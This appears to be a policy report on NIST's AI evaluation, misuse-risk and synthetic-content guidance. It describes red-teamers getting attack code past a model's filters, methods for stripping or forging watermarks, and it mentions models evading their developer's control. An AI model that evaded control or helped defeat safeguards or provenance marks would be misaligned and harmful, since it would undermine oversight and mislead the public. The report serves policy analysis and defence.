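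Annotators disagreed about what counted as a failure even in these simple tests. In one set of 741 judgements on whether an application had broken its rules, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell in the other 111 cases (15 per cent). The rules concerned matters such as plot spoilers and food allergies, which are easier to define than "hateful content" or a threat to "information integrity". This makes the participants' complaint about vague categories more credible.

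### Benchmarks and the TEVV-Athlon

NIST returned to evaluation methods in 2025, when it no longer had a deadline from the order. In March it began a project to write "zero drafts", early texts meant to give standards committees a starting point. The first topics included testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). NIST later released an outline of a proposed TEVV standard for comment. The standard would help organisations choose suitable tests for their own systems, and its appendices would contain practical examples and a summary of current methods.

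On 30 January 2026, eighteen months after the order's deadline, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a narrower and more technical draft, NIST AI 800-2. CAISI wrote the draft for technical staff who test language models and agents. In an automated benchmark evaluation, software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers.

The draft covers the stages of an evaluation in order. Evaluators first define what they want to learn and select benchmarks that measure it, then set up and run the tests, and finally analyse and report the results. Mistakes can happen at any stage. For instance, a company that wants to know whether a model can safely manage a customer's bank account would learn little from a benchmark of finance exam questions, even if it ran the test carefully.

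A related NIST publication on the statistics of benchmark scores recommends considering generalised linear mixed models, ExecutiveGov reported. These models can estimate the difficulty of individual questions as well as the ability of each AI system. NIST believes they can express the uncertainty in a score more precisely than simpler methods, provided the evaluator specifies the model correctly. The 2024 Profile lacks this kind of detail.

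AI 800-2 covers automated testing, so it does not fill the gap left by the red-teaming procedure. CAISI acknowledges that automated tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". In the ARIA pilot, NIST scored each application's risk from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. The travel application scored 0.72 when tested with prepared prompts and 2.88 when tested by red-teamers, while the meal planner scored 6.30 with prepared prompts and 3.39 with red-teamers. These are example results from one pilot, but they suggest that a developer who used only one method could miss problems that the other would find.

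NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026, and the document's last confirmed status is initial public draft. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers highlighted their findings on the reliability of AI agents. A coalition of 18 civil society groups asked for civil rights principles to become explicit requirements and for benchmarks in fields such as housing and lending, according to EPIC (2026), one of its members. CAISI said it expected to write guidelines for further types of evaluation, and NIST has since published a draft on testing for uplift.

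On 7 August 2026 NIST released a broader draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2). It describes a four-stage method for organisations to design assessments around their own aims. The finished assessment is called a "TEVV-Athlon", presumably after the decathlon. Its "Events" and "Tools" test the system and produce data on "Blocks", which relate to whatever the organisation wants to measure. If the company with the homework chatbot wanted to know whether pupils can rely on it, one Event could be a red-teaming session and another a classroom trial.

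The draft includes an example assessment and practical guidance, so it should help the company plan its tests more than MP-5.1-005 did. But NIST designed the method to be "extensible, adaptable, and customizable", and the company would still choose its own aims and measurements. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, welcomed this flexibility as a corrective for business leaders who rely on checklists. But it is a drawback for a regulator who wants to compare two companies' models, since each company may have measured something different.

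Comments on the TEVV-Athlon were due by 6 October 2026, more than two years after the deadline for the red-teaming guidelines. Meanwhile, NIST has begun offering its own tests. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that a new AI Technology Evaluation would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Keeping test data private makes it harder for developers to train their models on the answers.

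### Signs of use by developers

The CAMLIS exercise is the best-documented use of the Generative AI Profile for red-teaming. Four companies submitted products, which shows some willingness to be tested against NIST's categories. Their participation isn't evidence that any of them later changed a product or adopted the Profile in its own testing.

Industry comments on the proposed testing standard suggest that leading developers look first to their own methods. The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit supported by companies that build the most advanced models. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Forum draws on its members' expertise and its own series of technical reports, and asks for separate, detailed guidance on advanced general-purpose systems. This request implies that the Forum did not think a general standard would be enough for its members.

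TechNet (2025), a trade association of technology executives, told NIST that its members were already using "industry-approved and science-backed" testing methods. It praised the agency for helping companies design their own tests "rather than mandating prescriptive TEVV methods". Companies may find such guidance easy to accept partly because it requires few changes.

Similar practices at NIST and the leading laboratories would not settle the matter either. NIST based AI 800-2 partly on CAISI's experience of testing advanced models with American AI companies, so some of the draft's advice may have come from the developers. A system card (the report a company publishes about a new model) would be better evidence if the company named a NIST document in it as the reason for adding or changing a test.

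## Guidance on misuse of powerful foundation models

NIST's closest response to the 2023 order's red-teaming instruction was *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). It addresses the deliberate use of powerful models to develop weapons, break into computers, or produce sexual images of children or of adults who have not consented. NIST published two drafts while Biden was president and appears never to have finished the document.

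### Two drafts and no final version

NIST's AI Safety Institute released the first draft on 26 July 2024, the day it was due, and took comments until 9 September. The second draft came out on 15 January 2025, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025). That was 173 days after the deadline and five days before Trump revoked the order. The document had grown from 19 pages to 58, not counting endnotes.

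The consultation continued after the revocation. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments until 15 March 2025. Responses included the Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025), dated 14 March, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), dated 15 March. NIST had also based the second draft on the National AI Initiative Act, which a president cannot revoke, so it could have finished the document without the order.

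NIST seems not to have finalised the guidance. Its list of announcements from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which runs to 24 November 2026, includes the second draft but neither a final version nor a withdrawal. A March 2026 update to Werner (2024), *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, called the document "still an active and current initiative as of August 14, 2025". This is weak evidence because it comes from a company blog and the date was already seven months old. CAISI has since published narrower guidance, such as its January 2026 draft on benchmarks, and has new work under the pre-release testing framework that Trump ordered in June 2026.

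AI 800-1 is therefore best described as a dormant draft. If the order required finished guidelines, NIST had missed the deadline by almost six months when the order was revoked, so the change of president does not excuse the delay.

### The seven objectives

NIST organised both drafts around seven objectives. For each objective, it lists practices, recommendations for carrying them out, and records a company could keep to show what it did. The account below follows the second draft.

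Objective 1, identifying potential misuse, begins before training. The developer forecasts its model's capabilities from "proxy models", which are similar models already in use. It then writes threat profiles that describe who might misuse the model, the steps they would have to take, how the model would help with each step and what harm could follow. The developer also estimates how likely and serious that harm is.

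Objective 2 covers planning. The developer matches each worrying capability to safeguards, checks that it has the time and staff to build them, and decides in advance what to do if they turn out to be inadequate.

Objective 3 is to protect the model from unauthorised access, "if necessary". The main concern is theft of the weights. NIST suggests limiting which employees can access the weights, or requiring two people to act together. If a model is safe only while its weights stay secret, the developer should not build it until the risk of theft is low enough.

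Objective 4 covers measurement through capability tests, which show what the model can do, and red-teaming, which shows whether an attacker could get past the safeguards. NIST advises testers to get the best performance they can from the model, for example by giving it better prompts and tools, because attackers will do the same.

Under Objective 5, the developer puts safeguards in place, estimates the remaining risk and decides how to release the model. Objective 6 applies after release, when the developer watches for misuse and prepares to respond. The developer should also offer rewards for reporting flaws and promise not to sue or ban outside researchers who test the model in good faith.

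Objective 7 is disclosure. The developer publishes regular reports on its tests and safeguards, and shares confirmed cases of misuse with other developers and with databases of AI incidents. It can withhold details that would help an attacker.

### From threat profile to release

A fictional company, Larkfield, has trained a model that is good at programming. The company plans to sell access through an API, an interface that lets customers send requests to the model on Larkfield's servers.

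One of Larkfield's threat profiles describes a criminal gang that locks hospitals' files and demands payment to release them. The gang has to choose a target, break in, spread through the network, lock the files and collect the money. Larkfield expects its model to help the gang most with breaking in.

Larkfield starts with inexpensive tests, as NIST recommends. It uses "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. Larkfield's model solves 45 of 100 challenges, and the best publicly available model solves 30. A score below the public model's would have been some evidence that Larkfield's model added little risk. Because its model scored higher, Larkfield pays for a more realistic test on a simulated hospital network.

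That test suggests that the model could automate a task that takes 20 per cent of the gang's time on each attack. In the second draft, NIST calculates that each attack would then take 80 per cent as long as before, so the gang could carry out 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many, an increase of 25 per cent. If such attacks cause $400 million of damage a year and every gang uses the model, the added risk is $100 million a year. NIST warns that the real effect could be smaller, because the additional targets may be harder to attack, or larger, because cheaper attacks may attract more criminals.

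Larkfield next tests its safeguards by giving ten red-teamers two weeks to obtain working attack code from the model despite its filters. Two of them succeed. NIST advises comparing the red team's time, skill and resources with those of a real attacker. A gang could spend months trying, so the company should expect the safeguards to fail more often in practice than in the test.

Larkfield could improve the filters and repeat the test, delay the release, or give the model to verified security teams first so they can fix weaknesses before criminals find them. NIST notes that organisations are often slow to install fixes and some old systems no longer receive them, so this head start may achieve less than Larkfield hopes. Finally, the company must record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. NIST does not say whether $100 million of expected damage, or two successful red-teamers out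 of ten, is too much.

### Who sets the limit?

The clearest numerical threshold in AI 800-1 is in its definition of a dual-use foundation model. It takes this definition from the 2023 order. Such a model must have "at least tens of billions of parameters", the adjustable values it learns in training. The threshold determines only which models the guidelines cover.

NIST includes some conditions that an auditor could check. If a red team attempts a safe substitute for a dangerous task, the substitute should be at least as easy as the real task, because failing at a harder one would prove little. An appendix on chemical and biological misuse suggests three levels of access. A developer might check customers' identities before helping with literature reviews and experiment planning, also require proof of institutional affiliation for laboratory assistance, and heavily restrict help with spreading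 a harmful agent.

The company still decides how much overall risk to accept. In the first draft, NIST asked it to define a risk threshold for each threat profile and suggested documenting those thresholds. An outsider who saw them could have checked whether the company kept to its own limits. In the second draft, NIST instead advised the company to match capabilities to safeguards and consider its "risk tolerances".

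GovAI's *Response to the RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the Executive Order* recommended a more demanding approach, in which developers identify in advance which test results would indicate an unacceptable risk without further safeguards. For example, Larkfield could have decided before testing that a score above 40 on the hacking challenges would rule out a general release until it had stronger filters.

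The case against fixed limits is that the measurements are unreliable, so a strict limit based on a poor test could delay a harmless model or allow a dangerous one. NIST notes that results on one task may not predict performance on another, and that few methods exist for testing safeguards under realistic conditions. SIIA, the software industry association, wanted NIST to label practices "aspirational" if it could not yet offer technical guidance on them.

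This argument is a reason to be cautious about any particular number, but companies still need to choose one. NIST itself recommends a "margin of safety" that grows with uncertainty. The first draft defined this margin as the gap between a model's estimated risk and the most risk the company would accept. The second draft redefined it as the gap between the estimated risk and the risk expected in the real world. The new definition helps correct for errors in testing, but it doesn't set a level of risk at which the company should stop.

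### What changed between the drafts

NIST made several recommendations less strict in the second draft.

| Subject | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Define a threshold for each threat profile | Consider the organisation's risk tolerances |
| Release when risk is too high | Modify, delay or cancel it | Modify or delay it |
| Development when safeguards are inadequate | Change the plan or do not develop the model | Change the plan, including by delaying development |
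| Red teams | Rely on independent outside experts | Consider independence among other factors |
| Recipients of risk information | Independent people able to hold the company to account | Other developers and organisations, as appropriate |

The second draft was more detailed in other respects. NIST added a section on the responsibilities of other groups, including cloud providers, app stores and outside auditors. It also added an appendix on types of measurement and two that applied the guidelines, one to chemical and biological misuse and the other to hacking. The hacking appendix contains the 25 per cent calculation and advice on controlling for the cost of running a test, both far more specific than anything in the first draft.

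According to the Federal Register notice, the second draft included changes based on the first round of comments. Most of the evidence about who influenced which change comes from the commenters, who have an interest in taking credit. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for stronger regulation, also welcomed changes that matched its earlier feedback, including more detail on timelines.

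NIST only partly met SIIA's request. It did not label individual practices as aspirational, but it added a footnote acknowledging that the science may not yet allow a company to achieve some objectives fully. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked NIST to address systems of several AI agents, in which misuse could spread from one agent to another. NIST discussed agents in the hacking appendix but did not add a section on multi-agent systems.

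Some requests concerned scope. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) welcomed NIST's clearer statement of what the guidelines left out, and noted that the guidelines did not help developers prevent bias or unlawful discrimination. NIST could refer developers to its Generative AI Profile for those subjects.

### Open models and marginal risk

The dispute over open models arises because developers who let anyone download a model's weights cannot carry out parts of Objective 6. They cannot monitor every user, close a criminal's account or recall the model. NIST warned in the first draft that sharing weights "can significantly limit options to monitor for misuse".

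Supporters of open models object that guidelines designed around an API make any open release look irresponsible. They argue that a fairer test is marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and existing software. In their view, withholding a model that only repeats instructions found in any university library protects nobody and deprives researchers of a useful tool. Both drafts cite a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues on the effects of open models, which set out this approach.

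NIST moved towards this position. It had already told developers in the first draft to compare a model with the alternatives available to an attacker. In the second, it applied the concept of marginal risk throughout the document and removed the warning about monitoring quoted above. It suggested that developers consider offering a model through an API first, to learn about its effects before releasing the weights.

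The case for caution is that an open release is permanent. A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in an API model can add a filter or withdraw the model, but it can't do either with copies on other people's computers. In the second draft, NIST still says that options for reversing a release are "severely limited". An estimate of marginal risk can include this if the developer considers what people might later do with the weights, such as removing the safeguards, but that makes the estimate much less certain.

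Another problem is that NIST tells developers to include existing AI models in the baseline, among the tools that attackers already have. Suppose 10 per cent of attempts at some attack succeed without AI, and five successive models each raise the rate by two percentage points. Each developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk, but together the models would have doubled the success rate to 20 per cent.

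A fixed baseline, such as an attacker with internet access but no AI, would measure the whole increase. It would also attribute to the fifth developer help that the first four models already provide, even though withholding the fifth model would prevent only the last two points of the increase. A company deciding on a single release has good reason to use the moving baseline, but a government concerned about the total risk also needs the fixed one. NIST did not require developers to report both.

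### Measuring uplift

The most direct way to measure marginal risk is an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with an AI system and others attempt it without one. NIST returned to this subject on 24 November 2026 with a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801), and invited comments until 22 February 2027. The 90-day comment period was twice as long as the one for the first draft of AI 800-1.

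NIST had already given advice on such studies in the second draft of AI 800-1, in the appendix on chemical and biological misuse, which describes three types. The simplest covers tasks done on a computer or online. The second follows a whole plan from the first idea to the release of a harmful agent, without any physical work. The third takes place in a laboratory, usually with a harmless substitute for the dangerous material, and is the most informative and most expensive.

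The control group is essential, because some people would succeed without AI. NIST advises researchers to choose participants whose skills match those of the attacker in the threat profile, and to test those skills beforehand because people may misjudge their own ability. Participants need time to learn to use the model, and researchers must prevent the two groups from sharing information. In laboratory studies, participants should have several attempts, since people often improve after failing. Experts who grade work for comparison should generally not know who or what produced it.

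NIST recommends that studies have enough participants to rule out a worrying effect, which can take a large number. In a hypothetical study with 50 people in each group, 10 succeed without AI (20 per cent) and 15 succeed with it (30 per cent). The difference is 10 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much the result would vary by chance, is the square root of (0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 50) + (0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 50), or about 8.6 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −7 to +27 points, so the result is consistent both with no uplift and with a model that more than doubles the success rate.

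A developer could accurately describe this result as "no significant uplift", but that would be misleading. The study would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rise from 20 to 30 per cent, and few laboratories could accommodate that many.

Researchers can learn more from a small study by measuring several outcomes, and NIST suggests measuring speed and confidence as well as success. It also recommends examining the best performers separately. If most participants gain nothing from a model but two complete the whole task, the average will look reassuring even though those two may represent the real danger.

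The new draft's number may link it to AI 800-1. In the same month, NIST released *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a guide to attacks on AI systems, as SP 2400-102. The previous edition was NIST AI 100-2, so "100-2" seems to have become "102", and "800-1" would likewise become "801". If NIST had simply continued the old series, the new number would probably have ended in 805, because NIST had already used AI 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4.

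But the matching number may only mean that NIST restarted its count under the new name. The subjects also differ. Uplift studies are one method under Objective 4, and a guide to them would not replace AI 800-1's advice on theft, safeguards, release decisions or disclosure. SP 2400-801 is probably a partial successor at most.

### Developers' own frameworks

Much of AI 800-1 resembles what leading developers were already doing. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each explained how the company would test for dangerous capabilities and strengthen its safeguards as those capabilities appeared.

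NIST cited all three frameworks in its first draft, in a note on listing threat profiles. A note to its recommendation to publish test results cites reports by OpenAI on GPT-4 and by Anthropic on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For monitoring, NIST cited policies that Meta, Microsoft and others had prepared for the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. In these areas, NIST was partly writing down existing industry practice.

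Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, less than three weeks after NIST's second draft. Meta was probably keeping an earlier promise rather than following NIST. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it and other companies had promised to publish such frameworks before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025.

The companies' frameworks are clearer than the second NIST draft about when stronger measures apply, because each describes capability levels that trigger them. OpenAI's April 2025 revision, for example, sets its "High" level for biology at giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they could otherwise get. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. Both tests measure marginal risk. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable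 ones, which applies the moving baseline to company policy.

These thresholds are mostly qualitative, so two evaluators could disagree about what counts as "meaningful" help. Each company also writes its own thresholds and can change them. They still commit the company to more than a general instruction to consider its risk tolerance would.

NIST's draft is broader in other respects. It covers sexual imagery, legal protection for outside researchers and rewards for reporting flaws, while the companies' frameworks concentrate on catastrophic harm and leave most such matters to other policies. But the draft covers only deliberate misuse, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also consider what a model might do without a malicious user, such as evade its developer's control.

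Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all revised their frameworks since July 2024, so some later changes could reflect NIST's advice. None of the four companies appears to have said publicly that it added a test, changed a safeguard or delayed a release because of AI 800-1. Companies have little reason to claim they follow a draft that NIST could still change or abandon.

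## US guidance on labelling and detecting AI-generated content

Section 4.5 of Executive Order 14110 covered "synthetic content", meaning text, pictures, sound and video that AI or other software has generated or significantly altered. It set deadlines for three steps, each counted from the completion of the one before. The Commerce Department completed the first step and probably the second, but Trump revoked the order before the third was due.

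### Three linked deadlines

The Secretary of Commerce had 240 days, until 26 June 2024, to send the White House a report on existing tools and possible new ones. The report had to cover tracing where content came from, labelling and detecting AI content, preventing AI-generated sexual images of children or of adults who had not consented, testing the relevant software, and auditing synthetic content. Within 180 days of submitting the report, the Secretary was to develop guidance on the same subjects. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, then had another 180 days to tell federal agencies how to label and authenticate their own content. Finally, according to GovInfo's copy of the order, the council responsible for federal purchasing rules would consider changing them to reflect the guidance, but this step had no deadline.

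NIST released a draft report on 29 April 2024 and took comments until 2 June, according to its *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content*. On 26 July the White House announced that NIST had submitted its report and that agencies had completed all their earlier tasks on time, but it did not give the submission date. NIST's *Carrying Out Executive Order 14110* (2024), a summary dated 9 October, describes the submission as a memo from the Secretary of Commerce and adds that "A detailed report is being finalized." The order did not specify the report's length, so the memo probably met the first deadline.

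NIST published the detailed report, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), also known as NIST AI 100-4, on 20 November. It is unclear whether this completed the order's first step, the June report, or its second, the guidance. NIST calls it the agency's "first synthetic content guidance report" on its web page *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, which suggests the second. In that case, if the memo reached the White House on 26 June, the guidance was due by 23 December and NIST finished 33 days early. But NIST describes the document's purpose in almost the same words that the order uses for the first step. If it was the full version of the June report, it was 147 days late and the guidance never appeared. The document is more likely to be the guidance, because the order asked for guidance on "existing tools and practices", which it covers.

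OMB's 180 days would then have run from 20 November 2024 to 19 May 2025. Trump revoked the order 61 days into that period, and OMB appears never to have issued the instructions.

### Labels and signed metadata

Suppose someone posts a realistic AI-generated picture of a flooded hospital on a social network. The simplest way to warn viewers is a visible label, such as an icon in the corner of the picture or a notice beside it.

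Anyone can crop out a label that is just a small icon. Labels can also mislead people who see them. NIST cites research in which people trusted honest media less when its origin information was incomplete than when they saw none. Wording matters too, because "AI-generated" describes how a picture was made, while "manipulated" suggests an intention to deceive. NIST gives no error rate for labels and found little agreement on how to design them.

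Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its content. The best-known system for recording a file's origin in metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry-led group. Under this system, an image generator writes the picture's origin into the metadata, then uses a secret key to calculate a digital signature from both the picture and the metadata. A viewer's software checks the signature with a matching public key. The check fails if the picture or the metadata has changed since the signing.

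A file can lose its metadata completely. Many social networks remove it from uploads, often to protect privacy, and text usually loses it when copied between applications. A valid signature proves only who vouched for the information. A camera could sign a photograph that its own AI features had changed, and someone who extracted the camera's key could sign fakes.

NIST's report gives no error rates for C2PA. The coalition behind the system had evaluated it mainly by listing ways it could harm people and how to reduce those harms. NIST called for quantitative tests of whether such systems achieve their purpose.

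### Watermarks

A watermark puts the information into the content itself, so removing the metadata doesn't remove the watermark. A computer stores a pixel's brightness as a number, such as 200, or 11001000 in binary. Changing the last binary digit makes the number 201, a difference nobody can see, so a program can hide a message in the last digits of many pixels. But compressing the picture can change those digits and destroy the message.

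Newer watermarks spread a pattern across the whole picture. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) gives Google's SynthID-Image a robustness figure of over 99 per cent under common edits. Deliberate attacks are harder to resist. NIST cites a mathematical proof that adding random noise to a picture and then cleaning it up with software can remove any watermark that keeps the picture close to its original pixels. Watermarks built into the generation process may be more secure, but researchers have removed some of these too.

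Text is harder to watermark because it offers fewer places to hide a pattern. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a common scheme, a secret rule uses the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, and the model favours green tokens. Anyone who has the rule can check for the watermark by counting the green tokens.

If half the vocabulary is green at each step, a person writing 200 tokens would use about 100 green ones by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. A text with 140 green tokens is more than five standard deviations above the average, so it almost certainly carries the watermark. In a 20-token message, the same 70 per cent share is 14 green tokens, and a person would use at least that many by chance about 6 per cent of the time.

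Longer texts are also easier to detect after paraphrasing. In research that NIST cites, repeated paraphrasing by another model cut the detection rate to 20 per cent for texts of about 225 words. A separate study found that paraphrasing reduced detection only slightly for texts longer than about 400 words. Length doesn't help when the model has little choice of words, as when it completes "1 + 1 =".

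Attackers can also forge watermarks. In one experiment, researchers used their own model to write text that detectors attributed to a different, watermarked model 80 per cent of the time. Forgery could make a company's model look responsible for abusive material it never produced. A company can make forgery harder by keeping its detection method secret, but outsiders must then rely on the company to check content. They may also need a separate checking service for each company.

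None of this helps much with models that people can download and run themselves. The watermarking step is usually in the software that runs the model, so a user can switch it off without retraining the model.

NIST suggests that a watermark and signed metadata could complement each other, since the watermark is likely to survive an upload and the metadata can hold more detail. However, *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes how to produce "authenticated fakes", files with valid signed metadata that contradicts their watermark. Software that checked only the signature would accept such a file.

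### Fingerprints and detectors

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Platforms use shared databases of fingerprints to find known images of child sexual abuse. Fingerprinting adds nothing to the file that an uploader could strip out, but it can only find content whose fingerprint is already in the database.

A cryptographic fingerprint changes completely if a single pixel changes, so even a slightly edited copy no longer matches. A perceptual fingerprint stays similar when someone compresses or brightens a picture, but it sometimes matches unrelated pictures or misses altered copies. NIST does not say how often either mistake happens. It warns that AI models can reconstruct images from some perceptual fingerprints, which could expose victims if a database leaked.

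Detectors need no cooperation from whoever made the content. They look for traces of AI generation, such as unusually predictable wording or shadows that don't match the lighting. Their results vary widely, according to figures in NIST's report.

| Medium | Reported performance | What makes detection harder |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Accuracy of 61–70% in one study and 50–62% in another | Unfamiliar generators, compression and resizing |
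| Video | Accuracy of 62–99% across a 2023 survey | Unfamiliar generators, added noise and compression |
| Audio | Accuracy from 50% to well above 90% | Background noise, several speakers, languages other than English |
| Text | Little better than chance for short texts; AUC of about 90% for about 750 words | Paraphrasing, which left the best detectors at an AUC of about 80% or above |

AUC, or "area under the curve", is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI-generated item a higher score than a randomly chosen human-made one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 50 per cent.

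Even a detector with a high score can be misleading when most of the content is genuine. Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 essays, 50 of them written by a chatbot, with a detector that catches 90 per cent of AI essays and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. It would flag 45 AI essays and about 48 written by students, so more than half of the flagged essays would be genuine. Detectors are also more likely to misclassify English written by non-native speakers.

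For this reason, some researchers limit false alarms to a very low rate, such as 0.01 per cent, and then report how much AI content the detector still catches. With that limit, the teacher would expect about one false accusation in every 10,000 essays, but the detector would probably miss more of the chatbot's work.

### A survey with little advice

NIST AI 100-4 is mainly a survey, which NIST calls an "overview of technical approaches". NIST follows most sections with a list of topics for further research. An appendix lists about 40 tools without ranking them, and NIST states that mentioning a product does not mean endorsing it. NIST does advise using several techniques together where mistakes would have serious consequences, such as in election security.

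The report does not specify which mark developers should add, what edits it should survive or how many false alarms are acceptable. NIST says that whether an AUC of 0.95 is enough depends on how people will use the detector.

The chapter on sexual images is closer to guidance. It describes "emerging best practices", including filtering training data, blocking certain prompts, scanning a model's output and sharing fingerprints of confirmed abuse images. It also identifies a legal obstacle to testing that technical advice can't remove. A company that tests whether its model can produce sexual images of children might create illegal material, and US law gave companies no immunity for such tests.

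NIST had good reason not to name a preferred watermark in 2024, when researchers were still regularly breaking new ones. But it could have set out a standard test, with a fixed list of edits to apply to watermarked content and a fixed false-alarm rate at which to report results. Developers could then have compared their watermarks without agreeing on a passing score. The report is more technically detailed than the AI RMF, and it fulfils the first step of section 4.5. It fulfils the second step less well, which called for guidance that included "measures" for each purpose.

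### NIST's own tests

NIST compares tools through the GenAI challenge, its testing programme for generative AI. Some teams submit generators, and others submit detectors that try to identify the generators' output. As the generators improve, the detectors face a harder test.

The programme started with text. According to NIST's workshop slides, 6 teams made 48 valid generator submissions and 11 teams made 348 valid detector submissions. Detector submissions rose from 50 in the first round to 161 in the third, while the number of organisations making them fell from 11 to 7.

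Each detector scored every text from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning that AI was more likely to have written it. NIST measured the results by AUC and by Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the detector's score and the correct answer (1 for AI, 0 for human). For example, a score of 0.9 gives a squared gap of (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if AI wrote the text, but 0.9² = 0.81 if a human did. The Brier score therefore penalises confident errors heavily, which matters if a teacher or a court will act on the detector's answer.

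*2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)*, by Iyer, Seo and colleagues, reported the results in June 2025. It covers only text, and in October 2026 it was still the newest results report on the programme's page. NIST had also planned a pilot for image detectors, described in *2025 NIST GenAI (Pilot) Evaluation Plan for Image Discriminators*, by Awad, Iyer and colleagues.

NIST scheduled two new rounds for October 2026. The text round adds "prompters", teams that write the instructions for the generators. In the other round, teams embed watermarks in images and try to detect them. This watermark round could provide the common test missing from AI 100-4. Rounds on generating and detecting images and audio are due to follow.

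The AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended work on deepfakes in legal evidence, including a possible forensic benchmark from NIST. NIST's *GenAI* page on deepfakes describes a benchmark of this kind for 2026. NIST starts with realistic faces of people who don't exist, then swaps faces or bodies, changes the context, and alters some images to fool detectors. It cites research in which detectors' performance was 45–50 per cent lower in real use than in academic tests, so a detector's laboratory score would be weak evidence in court that its result is correct. NIST has not published results. Its description of the benchmark does not mention the Action Plan, so it may have begun the work for other reasons.

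### Who marks AI content

Most image generators apparently did not mark their output adequately before EU law required it. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* cites a survey in which 38 per cent of image generators had adequate watermarking and 18 per cent supported C2PA-style labelling. The paper dates from March 2026, five months before the EU requirement took effect, so the current shares are probably higher. There seems to be no comparable count for audio or video generators.

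*AI Watermarking* (2026) describes marking as "limited but growing" and most common for images. Meta puts a visible mark on the photorealistic images its AI generates, and Snapchat adds a small ghost icon. OpenAI said it would include C2PA metadata in its images, but it decided not to use a watermark it had developed for text.

There is even less evidence on whether platforms keep these marks. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports that social networks "routinely strip metadata on upload", but does not say how many do so. Researchers are working on ways to reconnect files with their lost metadata. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), for example, benchmarks such methods.

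Some platforms have added their own labels. YouTube introduced them for AI-generated music in October 2026 (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube labels AI-generated music*). On 2 December Meta announced that people posting realistic AI images, video or audio on Facebook and Instagram must label them, and that it would limit the reach of unlabelled posts. Harrison Dupré questioned whether Meta would enforce this effectively (2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*).

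NIST's report, AI 100-4, probably did little to cause this activity. Several of the practices, including Adobe's C2PA metadata and Google's SynthID watermarks, came before the report, and NIST used them as examples. No large developer appears to have given the report as its reason for marking content, and the report recommends so little that a company would struggle to show it was following the guidance.

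Legal duties better explain the recent growth. EU labelling rules took effect on 2 August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*). Generators already on the EU market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). Labels are also mandatory for some advertisements in India, China and New York (Rijo, 2026, *AI disclosure label*).

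*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) counts about 190 signatories to the EU's code of practice on marking, all of whom have promised to provide detection tools. It notes that Anthropic has begun watermarking text, two years after Google did. Google's earlier start shows that law is not the only motive for marking, and platforms have their own reasons to worry about deepfakes. The paper warns that marking could become a "compliance ritual" if only the companies can check whether their marks work.

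Section 4.5 might have had more influence if its later steps had been carried out. OMB's instructions would have required federal agencies to label their own content, and new purchasing rules could have given companies a commercial reason to supply labelling tools.

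## China's mandatory standard for labelling AI-generated content

China's internet regulator brought its rule on labelling AI-generated content and the accompanying technical standard into force on 1 September 2025. The standard had come out six months earlier, so before they had to comply, companies knew how large a label had to be and what to write in a file's metadata.

### A rule and a standard with one start date

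TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, released an earlier draft guide to labelling on 8 August 2023, according to Akin Gump's *Technical Committee Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023). The draft suggested a notice at least 20 pixels high in a corner of the screen. The committee gave the public three days to comment.

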